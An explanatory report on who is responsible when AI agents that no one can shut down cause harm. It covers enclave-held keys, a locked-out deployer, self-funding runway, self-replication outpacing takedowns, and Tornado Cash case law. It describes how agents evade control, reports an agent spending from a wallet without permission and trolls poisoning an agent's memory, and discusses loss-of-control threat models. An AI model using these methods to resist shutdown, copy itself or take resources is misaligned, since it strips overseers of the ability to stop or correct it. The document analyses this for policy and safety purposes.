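# Responsibility for autonomous AI agents that no one can shut down

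## What it means that no one can halt an agent

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as making payments or calling other software, without a person approving each step. Most agents run on a company's servers, and either the company or the customer whose account pays for the agent can switch it off. Some developers have begun to build agents that hold their own money, rent their own computing power and run on networks designed to have no off switch. An unstoppable agent is one that no single party can shut down, not even the person who launched it. When such an agent causes harm, a court must decide who is responsible, as in any other case, but it must also decide what to order when the agent is still running and nobody in the courtroom can turn it off.

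An agent's developer builds the model or the agent software. The deployer starts a particular agent. Suppliers provide what the agent needs to run or act, such as computing, payments, a model or an account. One person or company can fill several of these roles.

Qu, Zhao and colleagues wrote in *Self-Sovereign Agent* (April 2026) that no agent yet met their full definition of a self-sovereign agent, which must pay its own way, copy itself to new machines and adapt its own methods, all without human help. One reason they gave was that agents did not yet reliably earn more than they cost to run. Resisting shutdown alone requires less, and some agents can already do it. According to Hu and Rong in *Sovereign Agents* (2026), even the original developers cannot end an agent once it is running on Spore.fun, a platform where agents issue their own digital tokens to pay their costs.

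### The parts such an agent uses

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many independent computers share and check against one another. A private key is a secret number that lets its holder move funds or sign transactions on that record. No bank manages the account, so whoever holds the key controls the money, and the holder can be software.

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that runs when its conditions are met. Unless its author wrote in a power to change or remove it, nobody can do so afterwards, including the author, and the contract is called immutable. A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a sealed part of a processor whose contents the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter. Most mobile phones have one, which guards the data for face recognition. An agent that generates its private key inside an enclave can keep the key from everyone,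 including its deployer. A decentralized computing network is a market in which many independent owners rent out machines through a shared protocol, so an agent need not depend on a single provider.

The agent is usually separate from the smart contracts it uses. In a typical arrangement, the AI model runs on rented machines and uses its private key to send instructions to contracts. A contract given the same inputs in the same state does the same thing every time, whereas an agent, according to *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), may change its plan, interpret ordinary language and choose whom to deal with. The definition of such agents in *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of agents that trade and pay, excludes trading bots that follow fixed rules, tools that wait for a human to confirm each trade, and chatbots that only give financial advice.

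### Acting without approval, and resisting a stop

Hu and Rong distinguish autonomy, the degree to which an agent operates without continuous human direction, from sovereignty, the degree to which outsiders cannot shut it down on their own. The word "autonomous" tends to blur the two, but they vary independently. An agent on an ordinary cloud service may plan and trade for weeks with no human involvement, yet the cloud company can still shut it down immediately. A simple program that follows rigid rules on a blockchain has almost no autonomy but may be impossible to remove.

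*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026) draws nearly the same distinction, between "intelligence autonomy" and "execution autonomy". Companies that sell wallets for AI agents often claim that a wallet makes an agent autonomous. The paper argues that a wallet neither makes the agent more intelligent nor prevents its operator from switching off the server. It only spares people the trouble of approving payments.

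This distinction matters for responsibility. An agent's autonomy largely determines how much harm it can do and how well anyone could have predicted it, and its resistance to being stopped determines what anyone can do once the harm has begun. A rule aimed at clever agents may therefore miss a crude program that nobody can remove, and yet cover thousands of cloud agents that can be shut down.

Resistance comes in degrees. Hu and Rong's test is to ask who holds "override power", the ability to intervene decisively when something must stop or change. Truth Terminal, a chatbot that acquired a following and a sizeable holding of cryptocurrency, was out of reach in some respects, but it spoke to the public through an account on X, which the company could have suspended. Qu and colleagues sort agents into four levels:

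- At the lowest, ending a process or cancelling a password is enough to stop the agent.
- One level up, the agent covers its own costs but still runs on a particular host, which can shut it down however much money it has.
- Above that are agents that copy themselves to new machines faster than anyone takes the copies down.
- At the top, agents also revise their own methods as platforms change their defences, and the developer can launch one and walk away.

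These accounts describe two ways an agent can be beyond anyone's power to halt. In the first, nobody can interfere with the agent, because its key is in an enclave and its rules are in an immutable contract. In the second, the agent runs on ordinary rented servers, any of which the server's owner can switch off, but it has so many copies that losing one hardly matters. A hosting company can then comply fully with a court order and change very little.

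### Halting, confining, starving and undoing

Halting an agent means stopping it from running. When no single person can do that, other measures may remain, and other people usually control them.

One option is to confine the agent by leaving it running but cutting off what it can reach. Hu and Fangting (2026) suggest ways to do this in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, a work of speculative design about agents that outlive their owners. Trading websites can delist an agent, data services can refuse its requests, and the issuers of stablecoins (tokens that track the value of a currency, usually the dollar) can freeze its balance. They call this "quarantine rather than culling". Allen and colleagues note that two stablecoin issuers, Circle and Tether, already freeze tokens in response to sanctions requests.

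Starving an agent means depriving it of the money it runs on. An agent that cannot pay for its next transaction or its next hour of computing freezes. But as Hu and Fangting point out, anyone can reverse this kind of bankruptcy. A stranger who sends money to the agent's wallet, even decades later, can restart it, as long as the network it depends on still exists.

Halting an agent is separate from undoing its effects. Stopping an agent the day after a loss does not recover the money lost, and a court may be able to recover money from a person who received it even if the agent keeps running. A payment company can often reverse a fraudulent transfer, but blockchain transactions are final by design.

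Even when no single party can halt an agent, a large group sometimes can. In 2016 the Ethereum network acted against one program, The DAO, an early investment fund whose members voted on the blockchain. Hu and Fangting cite the episode to show how difficult this is, since halting one contract took a disputed change to the rules of the whole network. Such a change is hard to repeat.

### What "responsible" can mean

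Being responsible for a harm can mean being to blame for it, having caused it on purpose or through carelessness. It can also mean being liable to pay for it, which does not require blame. An employer commonly pays for damage caused by an employee's bad driving, and an insurer pays for accidents it had no part in. Finally, it can mean being obliged to prevent the harm, a duty that exists before anything has gone wrong. A landlord's duty to fit smoke alarms, for example, applies even if the building never catches fire.

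Philosophers add another sense of responsibility. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes being answerable, an obligation to justify and explain, from being a fitting target of blame. Someone who gave an agent incomplete instructions may owe an explanation for the gap without deserving blame, if she could not reasonably have known about it.

Many writers on autonomous machines worry about a "responsibility gap", in which nobody meets the conditions for responsibility. Hu and Rong report that scholars have since split this into several gaps, including those in blame, legal liability and duties for the future. The distinction is useful because one gap can arise or be closed without the others. A legislature can decide who pays without finding a culprit, and it can require precautions from a company that has done nothing wrong.

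A rule about unstoppable agents can aim to prevent harm, compensate the people harmed, or stop an agent that is still causing harm. It can achieve one of these aims without achieving the others. For example, a compensation fund could pay every victim in full while the agent keeps running.

### A worked example

Suppose that a named person deploys a trading agent and gives it $30,000. The agent buys and sells tokens, pays for its own computing and sends what is left to the deployer, who cannot stop it. Its trading then goes wrong, and other people lose $10 million.

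| Item | Figure |
|---|---|
| Money the agent starts with | $30,000 |
| Earnings | $400 a day |
| Payments for computing | $150 a day |
| Surplus sent to the deployer | $250 a day, or $91,250 a year |
| Size of the loss, if it happens | $10 million |
| Yearly chance of the loss, with no way to stop the agent | 5 per cent |
| Yearly chance of the loss, with a monitored stop function | 1 per cent |
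| Cost of keeping the monitored stop function | $50,000 a year |
| Everything the deployer owns | $200,000 |

A self-funding agent pays its running costs from money it holds or earns. Qu and colleagues set the threshold at the point where expected revenue at least equals operating cost, including the AI model, tools, computing, transaction fees and waste from failed attempts. An agent that earns $400 a day and spends $150 easily meets this threshold. If all its income stopped and it still held $30,000, it could keep paying for computing for 200 days.

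The deployer's position, profit without control, resembles a design that Qu and colleagues describe. In their "dual-wallet" model, each agent keeps a private wallet for its own needs and passes part of any surplus to a wallet it shares with its developer. If they shared a single wallet, the developer could hamper the agent by emptying it. Because the agent has its own wallet, the developer receives money without gaining that power. Qu and colleagues expect such profit-sharing arrangements to appear earlier than fully independent agents, because people have a motive to build them.

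A 5 per cent chance of losing $10 million each year is an expected annual loss of $500,000, more than five times what the deployer earns from the agent. The stop function reduces that to $100,000. These figures measure the victims' losses. Society as a whole loses much less, because most of the $10 million goes to other traders, who took the other side of the bad trades or profited from the price movements. This difference affects how much it is worth spending to prevent the loss, but not a victim's claim for compensation.

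The deployer's $200,000 would cover 2 per cent of the damage. The agent's original $30,000, if anyone could seize it, would raise that to 2.3 per cent.

### Four cases

How well a rule works depends heavily on who is left to apply it to. The same agent can cause the same loss in four different situations.

**(a) The deployer is known, solvent and within reach.** A court can summon this person and enforce its judgment. "Solvent" here means that the $200,000 exists and the deployer was paying ordinary debts before the loss, not that the deployer can pay $10 million.

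**(b) The deployer is known, but insolvent, dead or abroad.** Knowing whom to blame may then be of little use. Hu and Fangting imagine a family that holds the death certificate, the will and a court order while the dead man's wallet goes on trading. Their story is fiction, but nothing on a real blockchain shows whether a wallet's owner has died or is just asleep.

**(c) Nobody ever identifies the deployer.** Someone launched the agent and someone collects $250 a day, but the payments go to an anonymous wallet. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) asks what happens when an AI causes harm and has no identifiable human owner or guardian.

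**(d) Nobody deployed the agent, because it escaped its developer's control.** The figures stay the same, except that there is no deployer with $200,000 and the surplus collects in the agent's own wallet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "loss of control" to mean that AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Experts disagree about how likely this is, according to the report. Smaller breaches of authority have already happened. Grigera Naón (2026), in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*, describes an internal OpenAI model that did not escape but, in June 2026, spent nearly worthless test tokens from a wallet it had no permission to use.

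Allen and colleagues count both deliberate launch and escape as sources of unstoppable agents, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise warns that control can be lost because people choose to release highly agentic systems. The agent's origin may make no difference to stopping it, but it matters a great deal for blame. In cases (a) to (c) a person decided to set the agent running, whereas in case (d) the decisions open to criticism are those the developer made about security and testing. That developer may well be easier to find and much richer than the deployer in any of the other cases. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a related situation, in which an organisation believes it has retired its agents while copies of them keep running. The copies' actions are still attributable to the organisation that first deployed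 them, although nobody there is monitoring them any longer.

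## How an agent becomes hard to stop, layer by layer

How hard an agent is to stop depends mostly on the systems it runs on. Hu and Rong sort those systems into six layers: cables and data centres, internet protocols, the blockchain, the computing network, the secure enclave, and the agent itself. They use "infrastructural hardness" to mean how strongly these systems resist collapse or interference by any one party. Hardness is greater when many machines in many places do the computing, when only the agent holds its keys, and when rule changes need wide agreement. It also increases when the agent has enough money not to depend on any particular provider, when nobody can alter the code, and when earlier design choices are difficult to reverse. The same software has high hardness in an enclave on a decentralized network and low hardness on an ordinary cloud server.

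An operator can intervene precisely, by singling out one agent, or bluntly, by switching off equipment that the agent shares with other users. Hu and Rong write mainly about precise intervention, and they are right that it is rarely possible. A cable company cannot read encrypted traffic, and the owner of a machine cannot see into an enclave on it. But someone can unplug a machine without knowing what it is doing, so blunt intervention remains possible at most layers.

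### The six layers

Cables, wireless links and data centres form the physical layer. Telecommunications companies own and run the networks under national law. The owner of a data centre can cut the power to a machine and stop whatever is running on it. Cutting a single cable has much less effect, because traffic takes another route. Failures at this layer are therefore local, and they stop an agent only if all its copies are in the same place.

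Internet protocols split data into packets and route them by address. An internet provider can block an address, and a domain registrar can withdraw a website's name. But encryption prevents the provider from telling a trading instruction from a photograph, and an agent that moves to a new machine gets a new address. When this layer fails, some networks can no longer reach the agent, while others still can.

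The blockchain holds the agent's money and runs the smart contracts it uses. On a network such as Ethereum, thousands of validators each check every step, so one can leave without affecting the network. Validators acting together have much more power, as The DAO episode showed. Networks can also break down by accident. According to Allen and colleagues, Bitcoin has had no major outage for well over a decade, but some other blockchains have had several. During an outage, the agent's AI model may keep running, but the agent cannot move money held on that chain.

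The computing network matches jobs with machines whose owners rent them out, usually for tokens. Each owner can switch off their own machine. The people who run the network may have wider powers than the word "decentralized" suggests. Phala, whose network hosts Spore.fun, announced that it was ending all use of SGX, an older Intel enclave technology, after researchers presented an attack on it at a 2025 conference. Any program that depended on SGX had to move to newer hardware or stop.

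The secure enclave prevents the machine's owner from reading the agent's memory and keys, but the owner can still turn the machine off. The processor's manufacturer cannot read the memory or keys remotely either. This layer fails when somebody extracts them.

The top layer is the agent itself, including its model, instructions, memory and keys. People may be able to influence it without technical access. In *Spore in the Wild*, a case study of Spore.fun, Hu and Rong (2025) report that internet trolls repeated an insult so often that it entered an agent's stored memory and the agent began to echo it. An agent can also fail at this layer by making bad decisions or running out of money.

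Hu and Rong observe that every layer gives an agent some protection. A failure at any layer can still harm the agent, so if there is only one copy, the weakest layer matters most. For example, an immutable contract does little to protect an agent whose only server is in a known building.

### How an enclave keeps a key from the deployer

Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* describes an experiment from 2024 that gave an agent called TEE_HEE sole control of an Ethereum wallet and an account on X. The wallet was the easier part. In outline, the method works like this:

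1. The deployer publishes the agent's code and loads it into the enclave. The processor computes a hash of the code, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character.
2. Once running, the code generates a random private key inside the enclave. The processor encrypts whatever the enclave writes to the machine's main memory, so the owner sees only scrambled data.
3. The code works out the public address that belongs to the key and releases only the address. People can now send money to the agent. The program contains no instruction that would reveal the key, and the deployer cannot add one without changing the hash.
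4. To survive a restart, the agent has to store the key somewhere. It seals the key, which means encrypting it so that only the same code in a genuine enclave can recover it. On some processors the sealing depends on a secret built into the chip. Some networks instead use a key-management service, which checks the enclave before it hands over a key.

A wallet suits this arrangement well because, as Algithami notes in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026), no one else can revoke the holder's control of a private key.

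The account on X took more work, because people can usually recover an account after losing the password. The makers gave the enclave the login details of an email account with no recovery options. The code changed the email password to one it had generated, then did the same for X. It also removed any phone number, connected app or open session that a human could have used to get back in, though X could still suspend the account.

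TEE_HEE could still be stopped. It ran on one machine, which its makers could unplug, and depended on an outside service, OpenRouter, for its model's answers. The code also released the passwords after seven days so that the makers could take the account back. An enclave enforces whatever code it runs, including any that lets the deployer back in. A developer could also use an enclave to build in a pause function that nobody can later remove.

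### What remote attestation proves

Outsiders cannot look into the enclave, but they can check the deployer's claims through remote attestation, a signed statement from the processor about what is running inside. In the TEE_HEE experiment, the attestation had four main parts: a hash of the code and its settings, some data chosen by the program (here the name of the X account), a report on whether the machine's built-in software was up to date, and a chain of signatures leading back to Intel. A sceptic could compile the published code, compare the hashes and check the signatures. If everything matched, she had good evidence that this code, running in a genuine enclave, had taken control of the account.

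She would still have to read the code to learn whether it was safe or had a back door. Allen and colleagues point out that this is a serious limit when the code is secret, because a matching hash then shows only that some unknown program ran correctly.

Attestation also does little to show whether an agent has shut down permanently. For *Trustless Autonomy*, Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) interviewed eight people with experience of deploying decentralized agents. One said it was very difficult to prove that an agent had shut down irreversibly. This is a practical problem for a court, because a deployer who reports that the agent has stopped may be unable to prove it.

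### What hardware attacks mean for "cannot"

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack named TEE.fail. The Hacker News (2025) reports that their device cost under $1,000 in ordinary electronic parts and extracted secret keys from both Intel and AMD enclaves. The device sits between the processor and the memory and records the data that passes between them. Encryption did not prevent the attack because, as *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains, the affected processors always turn the same data at the same memory address into the same scrambled text. An observer who cannot read the text can still see when it repeats and use the repetitions to work out the secret.

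The researchers also forged an attestation with nonsensical contents that still passed at Intel's highest trust level, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. Intel says it does not claim that its enclaves resist physical attacks of this kind, and an update to the processor's internal code cannot repair the memory encryption. AMD took the same view in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and said it planned no mitigation.

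These attacks require someone to install a device in the machine, so a well-guarded data centre protects the key better, as *TEE Anchor* notes. But the data centre belongs to a known company, which a court can order to switch off the machine. The builder of an unstoppable agent can avoid this by using a network of anonymous owners, but any of them can open the case and attach a device. Some attacks do not need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes one that used only software to extract the root secret on which the attestations of AMD's EPYC Milan processors depend.

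A deployer who says he "cannot" use the agent's key is therefore making a claim about access, skill and cost. That may well be true if he rented a stranger's machine and knows nothing about hardware, but it is much less convincing from an engineer who owns the machine. Attestations can also be forged, so a deployer who secretly kept control could produce apparently valid proof that he had given it up. The same weaknesses might occasionally help the victims, because investigators who managed to find and seize the right machine might be able to recover the key and the money.

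Processor manufacturers such as Intel and AMD can also revoke their trust in a particular processor's signing key, or declare an old version of its built-in software insecure. Revocation makes attestation checks fail, but it does not stop any program from running. Services that require a valid attestation will reject the agent. If the key-management service is one of them, an agent that restarts may never get its key back. An agent that sealed its key locally and uses only services that don't check attestation can carry on as before. Revocation also affects everyone else who uses the same processor.

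Key management can bring back the kind of central authority that the enclave was supposed to remove. Phala says a restricted group of "gatekeepers" protects its network's master key. Anyone who relies on that network trusts the gatekeepers as well as the chip.

### How long the money lasts

All of this costs money, and an agent with none left soon stops. *ClawCoin* (2026), a proposal for a currency designed for AI agents, uses a simple equation: an agent's funds in the next period equal its present funds plus revenue minus operating cost. If income and costs stay constant, this gives the agent's runway, the time before its money runs out:

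**days left = funds ÷ (daily costs − daily income)**

The formula applies only when costs exceed income. Otherwise the funds never run out and there is no limit. For the trading agent in the worked example, which starts with $30,000 and sends only its surplus to the deployer, the results are as follows:

| Situation | Income per day | Computing cost per day | Runway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | $400 | $150 | No limit |
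| Computing triples in price | $400 | $450 | 600 days |
| Income stops | $0 | $150 | 200 days |
| Income stops and computing triples in price | $0 | $450 | About 67 days |

At normal prices, the agent's income would have to fall by more than 62.5 per cent, from $400 a day to below its daily costs of $150, before it began to use up its savings. Freezing only the savings would not stop it, provided the income kept arriving in a form it could spend. To stop the agent quickly by financial means, somebody would have to block both its savings and its income.

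How long the agent can run depends as much on the price of computing as on its balance. *ClawCoin* points out that a fixed number of dollars buys less work when computing becomes more expensive. Tripling the price would therefore cut the 200 days to about 67. At normal prices, a $1,500 gift from a stranger would add ten days.

The formula assumes steady income, which no trader has. The agent also trades with its reserve, so one bad week could bankrupt it much sooner. But the agent can cause other people a $10 million loss without shortening its own runway.

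### Agents that people have built

Spore.fun is the best-documented attempt to make agents fund themselves. Marvin Tong and the Phala team launched it on 25 December 2024. Each agent promoted its own token on X and paid for its computing from the proceeds. According to Hu and Rong's case study, an agent whose token reached a total value of $500,000 could create offspring, and one that missed the target within a set period, such as 14 days, was supposed to destroy itself. The original agent had 13 descendants over four more generations. Automated traders damaged many launches by buying up new tokens the moment they appeared, and the developers had to rewrite the launch procedure twice. By 18 May 2025 only the original agent had survived, with $114,072 in its wallet.

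The published accounts disagree about whether the developers could have stopped these agents. In 2026 Hu and Rong wrote that even the original developers could not terminate an agent after deployment, but their own 2025 case study mentions a "kill switch" that let the developers end any agent at will. A developer also told Hu and colleagues that the server stopped running an agent if its token's market value fell for two weeks. The difference between an automatic rule and a power to intervene might partly explain the disagreement, but it does not account for the claim that developers could end agents at will. On this evidence, Spore.fun in early 2025 should not be treated as beyond its makers' control. X could also restrict the agents, since it limits how often an account can post and can suspend automated accounts that it considers manipulative.

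Truth Terminal became much more famous, though it had much less protection against being shut down. Andy Ayrey launched the chatbot in June 2024, and it persuaded the investor Marc Andreessen to give it $50,000 in Bitcoin. Supporters then created a token, GOAT, which was briefly worth a total of $1 billion. But Nous Research cited Truth Terminal as an agent that could not prove its independence, because a human had to copy and post its replies and its creator held the passwords and keys. Ayrey could therefore have stopped it, and X could have closed its account. He considered putting its assets into a charitable trust with a board of trustees, which would have added human control. A BBC headline from October 2025, cited by Qu and colleagues, described the AI as "fighting to become a person", so the project seems to have still been active then.

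Freysa was unstoppable in a narrower sense, because its power was limited to a pool of prize money that people tried to persuade it to pay out. Hu and Rong report that nobody could override its decisions about the money except by persuading it. Their paper describes the experiment in the past tense and does not mention an agent still running.

*Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes a recent attempt at a self-funding agent. A blockchain program charges the agent for every cycle of operation and does not run the next cycle if the agent's account is too low. Before the designers added this feature, a patron paid the bills. The agent now has its own account but does not yet earn anything, so it will run out of money unless somebody tops up the account. Whoever provides the money can stop the agent by no longer paying.

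None of these agents both earns steadily and has been proven to lack an off switch. Qu and colleagues mention an agent that wrote more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week, and a model that costs roughly a dollar an hour to run, or $168 for a week of continuous work. These are different systems, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that modest earnings could cover an agent's running costs.

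### From one machine to many copies

Only the top two of Qu and colleagues' four levels involve copying. An agent reaches level 3 when it can rent new machines, transfer its keys, instructions and memory to them, and resume work without human help. At level 4 it can also test and install changes to its own methods, so a platform's new defence no longer ends its business.

The condition for surviving at level 3 is that new copies appear faster than others take them down. Qu and colleagues write this as

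**λ(spawn) > λ(takedown)**

where each λ is a rate, such as copies per week. The inequality describes an average, and a small group of copies can still die out through bad luck. Suppose that each copy produces new ones at 1.25 times the rate at which hosts remove it, and that these events are independent. A standard calculation then gives a family that starts with one copy an 80 per cent chance of eventually dying out. With ten copies at the start, the chance is about 11 per cent. A coordinated shutdown would be more effective than these figures suggest, because the removals would no longer be independent.

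Copies also cost money. If extra copies earned nothing, the agent in the worked example could afford to run two copies in total indefinitely, at $300 a day out of an income of $400. It would have to cut what it sends its deployer from $250 a day to $100. A third copy would put it $50 a day in deficit, and its reserves would run out after 600 days.

It is hard for an agent to both copy itself and keep its key protected in an enclave. A key that can never leave one enclave is lost if that machine fails, whereas a key that the agent can send to new machines is easier to steal. A key-management service can solve this by giving the key to every enclave that passes its checks, but the agent then depends on the people who run the service.

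The AI model poses a similar problem. If the agent uses a commercial model over the internet, all its copies depend on the same provider, which can close the account. An open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, removes that dependence. Hu and Long (2026) note in *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* that a service called Venice already sells the use of such models for cryptocurrency without requiring an account.

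In a survey from the research group IC3, Allen and colleagues define "unstoppable autonomous agents" as autonomous agents that cannot be shut down. Such agents may also have wallets, social media accounts and other tools, but the definition doesn't require them. An agent that is funded by donations and never changes its methods could therefore qualify, although it would fall well short of Qu and colleagues' full definition. The IC3 definition is useful for questions of responsibility because it applies whether or not the agent supports itself. Its weakness is that "cannot" is absolute, while whether an agent can be shut down depends on the attacker's access and resources.

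Current AI models probably have most of the technical skill needed to copy themselves. The IC3 survey cites tests in which models created working copies of themselves on the same machine. In other tests, models completed many of the steps needed to reach outside servers but not all of them, and identity checks were a particular obstacle. These abilities are improving quickly. The survey cites METR, an organisation that tests AI models, which found that the length of task leading agents can complete on their own has doubled about every seven months since 2019, with signs that the pace is increasing.

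This trend does not show that a model would try to copy itself or could pay for the copies. Passing identity checks also requires access that greater skill does not automatically provide, though an agent can avoid the checks by using services that sell computing without accounts. The OpenAI model that spent tokens from a wallet without permission in June 2026 showed that an agent may take resources it can reach even when nobody has told it to. Earning a reliable income is a separate ability, and Qu and colleagues found no comprehensive benchmark that measures an agent's revenue and costs together.

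Even a well-protected agent needs things other people supply. One developer told Hu and colleagues that most agents would collapse without data feeds or access to outside software. The table lists the main dependencies.

| What the agent needs | Who can take it away | How easily the agent can replace it |
|---|---|---|
| A machine with power and a connection | The machine's owner, the data centre or the internet provider | Easily, if it has money and a copy elsewhere |
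| An AI model | The provider, if the model is a commercial service | Easily, if an open-weight model is good enough |
| A working blockchain | Validators acting together, or an accidental outage | With difficulty, because its money and contracts are there |
| Money it can spend | Stablecoin issuers, exchanges and paying customers | Depends on which tokens it holds and who will trade with it |
| Its private key | Anyone who breaks the enclave, or a key-management service that refuses access | Not at all, if no other copy of the key exists |
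| A valid attestation | The processor's manufacturer | By moving to a different processor, if it can take its key along |
| Prices and other data | The companies that supply them | Usually, though often at lower quality |
| An account on a platform such as X | The platform | By opening another, if it can pass the identity checks |

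## What courts have decided about software that nobody controls

The closest court decisions so far involve smart contracts rather than AI agents. Judges have had to decide whether a government can put sanctions on code, whether it can punish the people who wrote or ran the code, and whether victims can collect from a group with no leader.

### Sanctions on the code

Tornado Cash is a mixer, a set of smart contracts on Ethereum that hides where cryptocurrency came from. A user deposits a fixed amount, say 100 ether (Ethereum's own currency), into a pool contract and receives a password. With the password, the user can later withdraw 100 ether to a different wallet. An observer can easily match the withdrawal to the deposit if only one person is using the pool, but this becomes very hard when there are thousands of users.

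The Fifth Circuit's *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024) describes how the developers of Tornado Cash gave up control of its pools. Developers including Roman Storm, Alexey Pertsev and Roman Semenov put the contracts on Ethereum in 2019, and at first they could update the pools. In 2020 they held a "trusted setup ceremony" with more than 1,100 participants, which made at least twenty contracts, including the pools, immutable. The developers then announced a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), a group that runs a project by votes recorded on a blockchain. Holders of the TORN token could vote in it if they first locked up their tokens, but most never did.

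The pools were only one part of the project, and people could still change other parts.

| Part of Tornado Cash | What it did | Could anyone change it after 2020? |
|---|---|---|
| Pool contracts | Mixed the deposits | No |
| Governance contract | Held the tokens of people who wanted to vote | Yes |
| Relayer registry | Listed third parties who paid network fees for users | Yes |
| Website | Gave ordinary users an easy way to reach the pools | Yes |

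Every withdrawal incurs a network fee, and a user who sent ether to the new wallet to pay it would reveal the link he wanted to hide. Relayers solved this problem by paying the fee and deducting it from the withdrawal, along with a charge for their service. On most of these transactions, the registry also collected a fee from the relayer and passed it to people who had locked up their TORN. Some holders could therefore earn money from the project, although none of it came from the pools.

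OFAC, the US Treasury office that administers sanctions, blacklisted the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash in August 2022. The sanctions covered its website and 37 smart contracts, including at least twenty that nobody could change. OFAC alleged that people had used the service to launder more than $7 billion, including over $455 million stolen by North Korea's Lazarus Group, according to *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer*, by Levin, McDonald and colleagues. OFAC did not claim that North Korea owned or ran the software. The sanctions barred Americans from using Tornado Cash's pools, and some of the companies that assemble Ethereum's transactions began to exclude those involving Tornado Cash.

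Six users with lawful reasons for wanting privacy sued the Treasury. One had used the mixer to donate to Ukraine's war effort without attracting Russian hackers' attention. A district court in Texas sided with the Treasury, but the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, reversed that decision on 26 November 2024.

The main statute was the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets the President block property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The Treasury therefore had to show that there was a foreign person, property, and an interest connecting the two. The judges ruled only on whether the immutable contracts were property. They did not defer to OFAC's reading of "property", because the Supreme Court had ended that kind of deference earlier in 2024.

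Judge Don Willett wrote for the court that property, in its ordinary meaning, is something capable of being owned. An owner must have some power over a thing, though not absolute power, and the power to keep others out is among the most important. Nobody had any such power over the pools, because their developers could not alter or delete them and no one could stop a stranger from using them.

Willett added that the sanctions had not stopped the North Korean hackers from retrieving their money. This supports the decision less well than the argument about keeping others out, because a sanctioned person's cash in a foreign safe is also beyond the Treasury's physical reach, and it is plainly property.

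The Treasury also relied on OFAC's own regulations, which define property to include "contracts of any nature" and "services of any nature". The court reasoned that everything on OFAC's long list, from bank deposits to patents, was something a person could own, so the general words at the end of the list had to be limited to things that can be owned. It also held that the software was neither a contract nor a service.

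A contract needs at least two parties, and the court reasoned that an immutable smart contract has no operator who could accept a user's offer or make a different one. The district court had compared the pools to a vending machine, which is a standing offer to anyone with a coin. Willett answered that a vending machine has an owner, who can restock it, unplug it or destroy it. If Tornado Cash's developers ever made an offer to the public, they withdrew it permanently when they gave up control.

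The court adopted a dictionary definition of "service" that requires human effort, and the pools involved none. They were closer to a tool that someone uses to perform a service, and they did nothing until a user made a deposit or entered a password.

The judges acknowledged the "real-world downsides of certain uncontrollable technology" falling outside the sanctions law, but said only Congress could change a statute written before the modern internet. They did not decide whether Tornado Cash was an "entity" that OFAC could sanction, or whether it had an interest in the contracts. Levin and colleagues note that the court's reasoning does not clearly extend to contracts that somebody can still change.

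The Treasury took Tornado Cash off its sanctions list in March 2025 but left Semenov on it. A month later the Texas district court declared the designation of Tornado Cash unlawful and barred the Treasury from enforcing it. A similar case in the Eleventh Circuit, which might have produced a conflicting decision, ended in July 2025 without a ruling on the merits. The Fifth Circuit's opinion binds courts in only three states. Courts elsewhere may find it persuasive but don't have to follow it.

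### Prosecuting the people behind it

*Van Loon* protected the contracts from sanctions but not their developers from prosecution. US prosecutors had charged Storm and Semenov in August 2023 with three conspiracies: to launder money, violate sanctions, and operate an unlicensed money-transmitting business. Storm could no longer change the pools, and the prosecution concentrated on the parts around them that he and his partners had kept running and improving, especially the website and the relayer system.

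In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Storm on the money-transmitting count, which carries up to five years in prison, but could not agree on the other two. As of the last report, his motion for acquittal was still pending and the court had set a retrial for April 2027.

The charge raises the question of who transmits money when software moves it. US businesses that transmit money must register with FinCEN, the Treasury bureau for financial crime, and monitor their customers. According to Allen and colleagues, FinCEN's 2013 guidance separates "users" of virtual currency from "exchangers" and "administrators", and treats only the last two as money transmitters. A person who spends or holds his own coins is a user.

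FinCEN's guidance of May 2019 applied this approach to newer products. For digital wallets it looks at four things:

- who owns the money
- where it is stored
- whether the owner deals directly with the payment network
- whether the company in the middle has total independent control over the money

A company is a money transmitter if it keeps its customers' private keys and sends payments for them, but not if it sells software that lets customers hold their own keys. FinCEN made the same distinction for mixers, between providers of an anonymizing service, who accept and pass on other people's money, and providers of anonymizing software, who only supply a tool.

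The test is whether someone operates a service, because the regulations define money transmission as accepting value from someone and transmitting it to another person or place. FinCEN said that when a decentralized application transmits money, the application, its owners or operators, or both may count as the transmitter. A developer who has only written the application is not a transmitter, because they have accepted no value, but one who deploys it to transmit money may be.

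Storm's conviction does not show that he failed this test. A defendant can violate the criminal statute either by failing to register or by transmitting money that he knows to be the proceeds of crime, and prosecutors dropped the registration part of the charge before trial. Judge Katherine Polk Failla had ruled in 2024 that the statute does not require a transmitter to control the funds. If higher courts accept that reading, a person who never touches customers' money can satisfy FinCEN's guidance and still commit a crime by running a system that he knows criminals are using.

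Roman Sterlingov's case was much simpler. He operated Bitcoin Fog, an older mixer that took custody of its customers' bitcoin. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that an appeal court upheld his conviction in September 2026 after considering whether prosecutors could try him in Washington and whether the forensic evidence linking him to the service was reliable. The hard part with a custodial mixer is identifying the operator, whereas Tornado Cash's developers were already known and the dispute was about what they were still doing.

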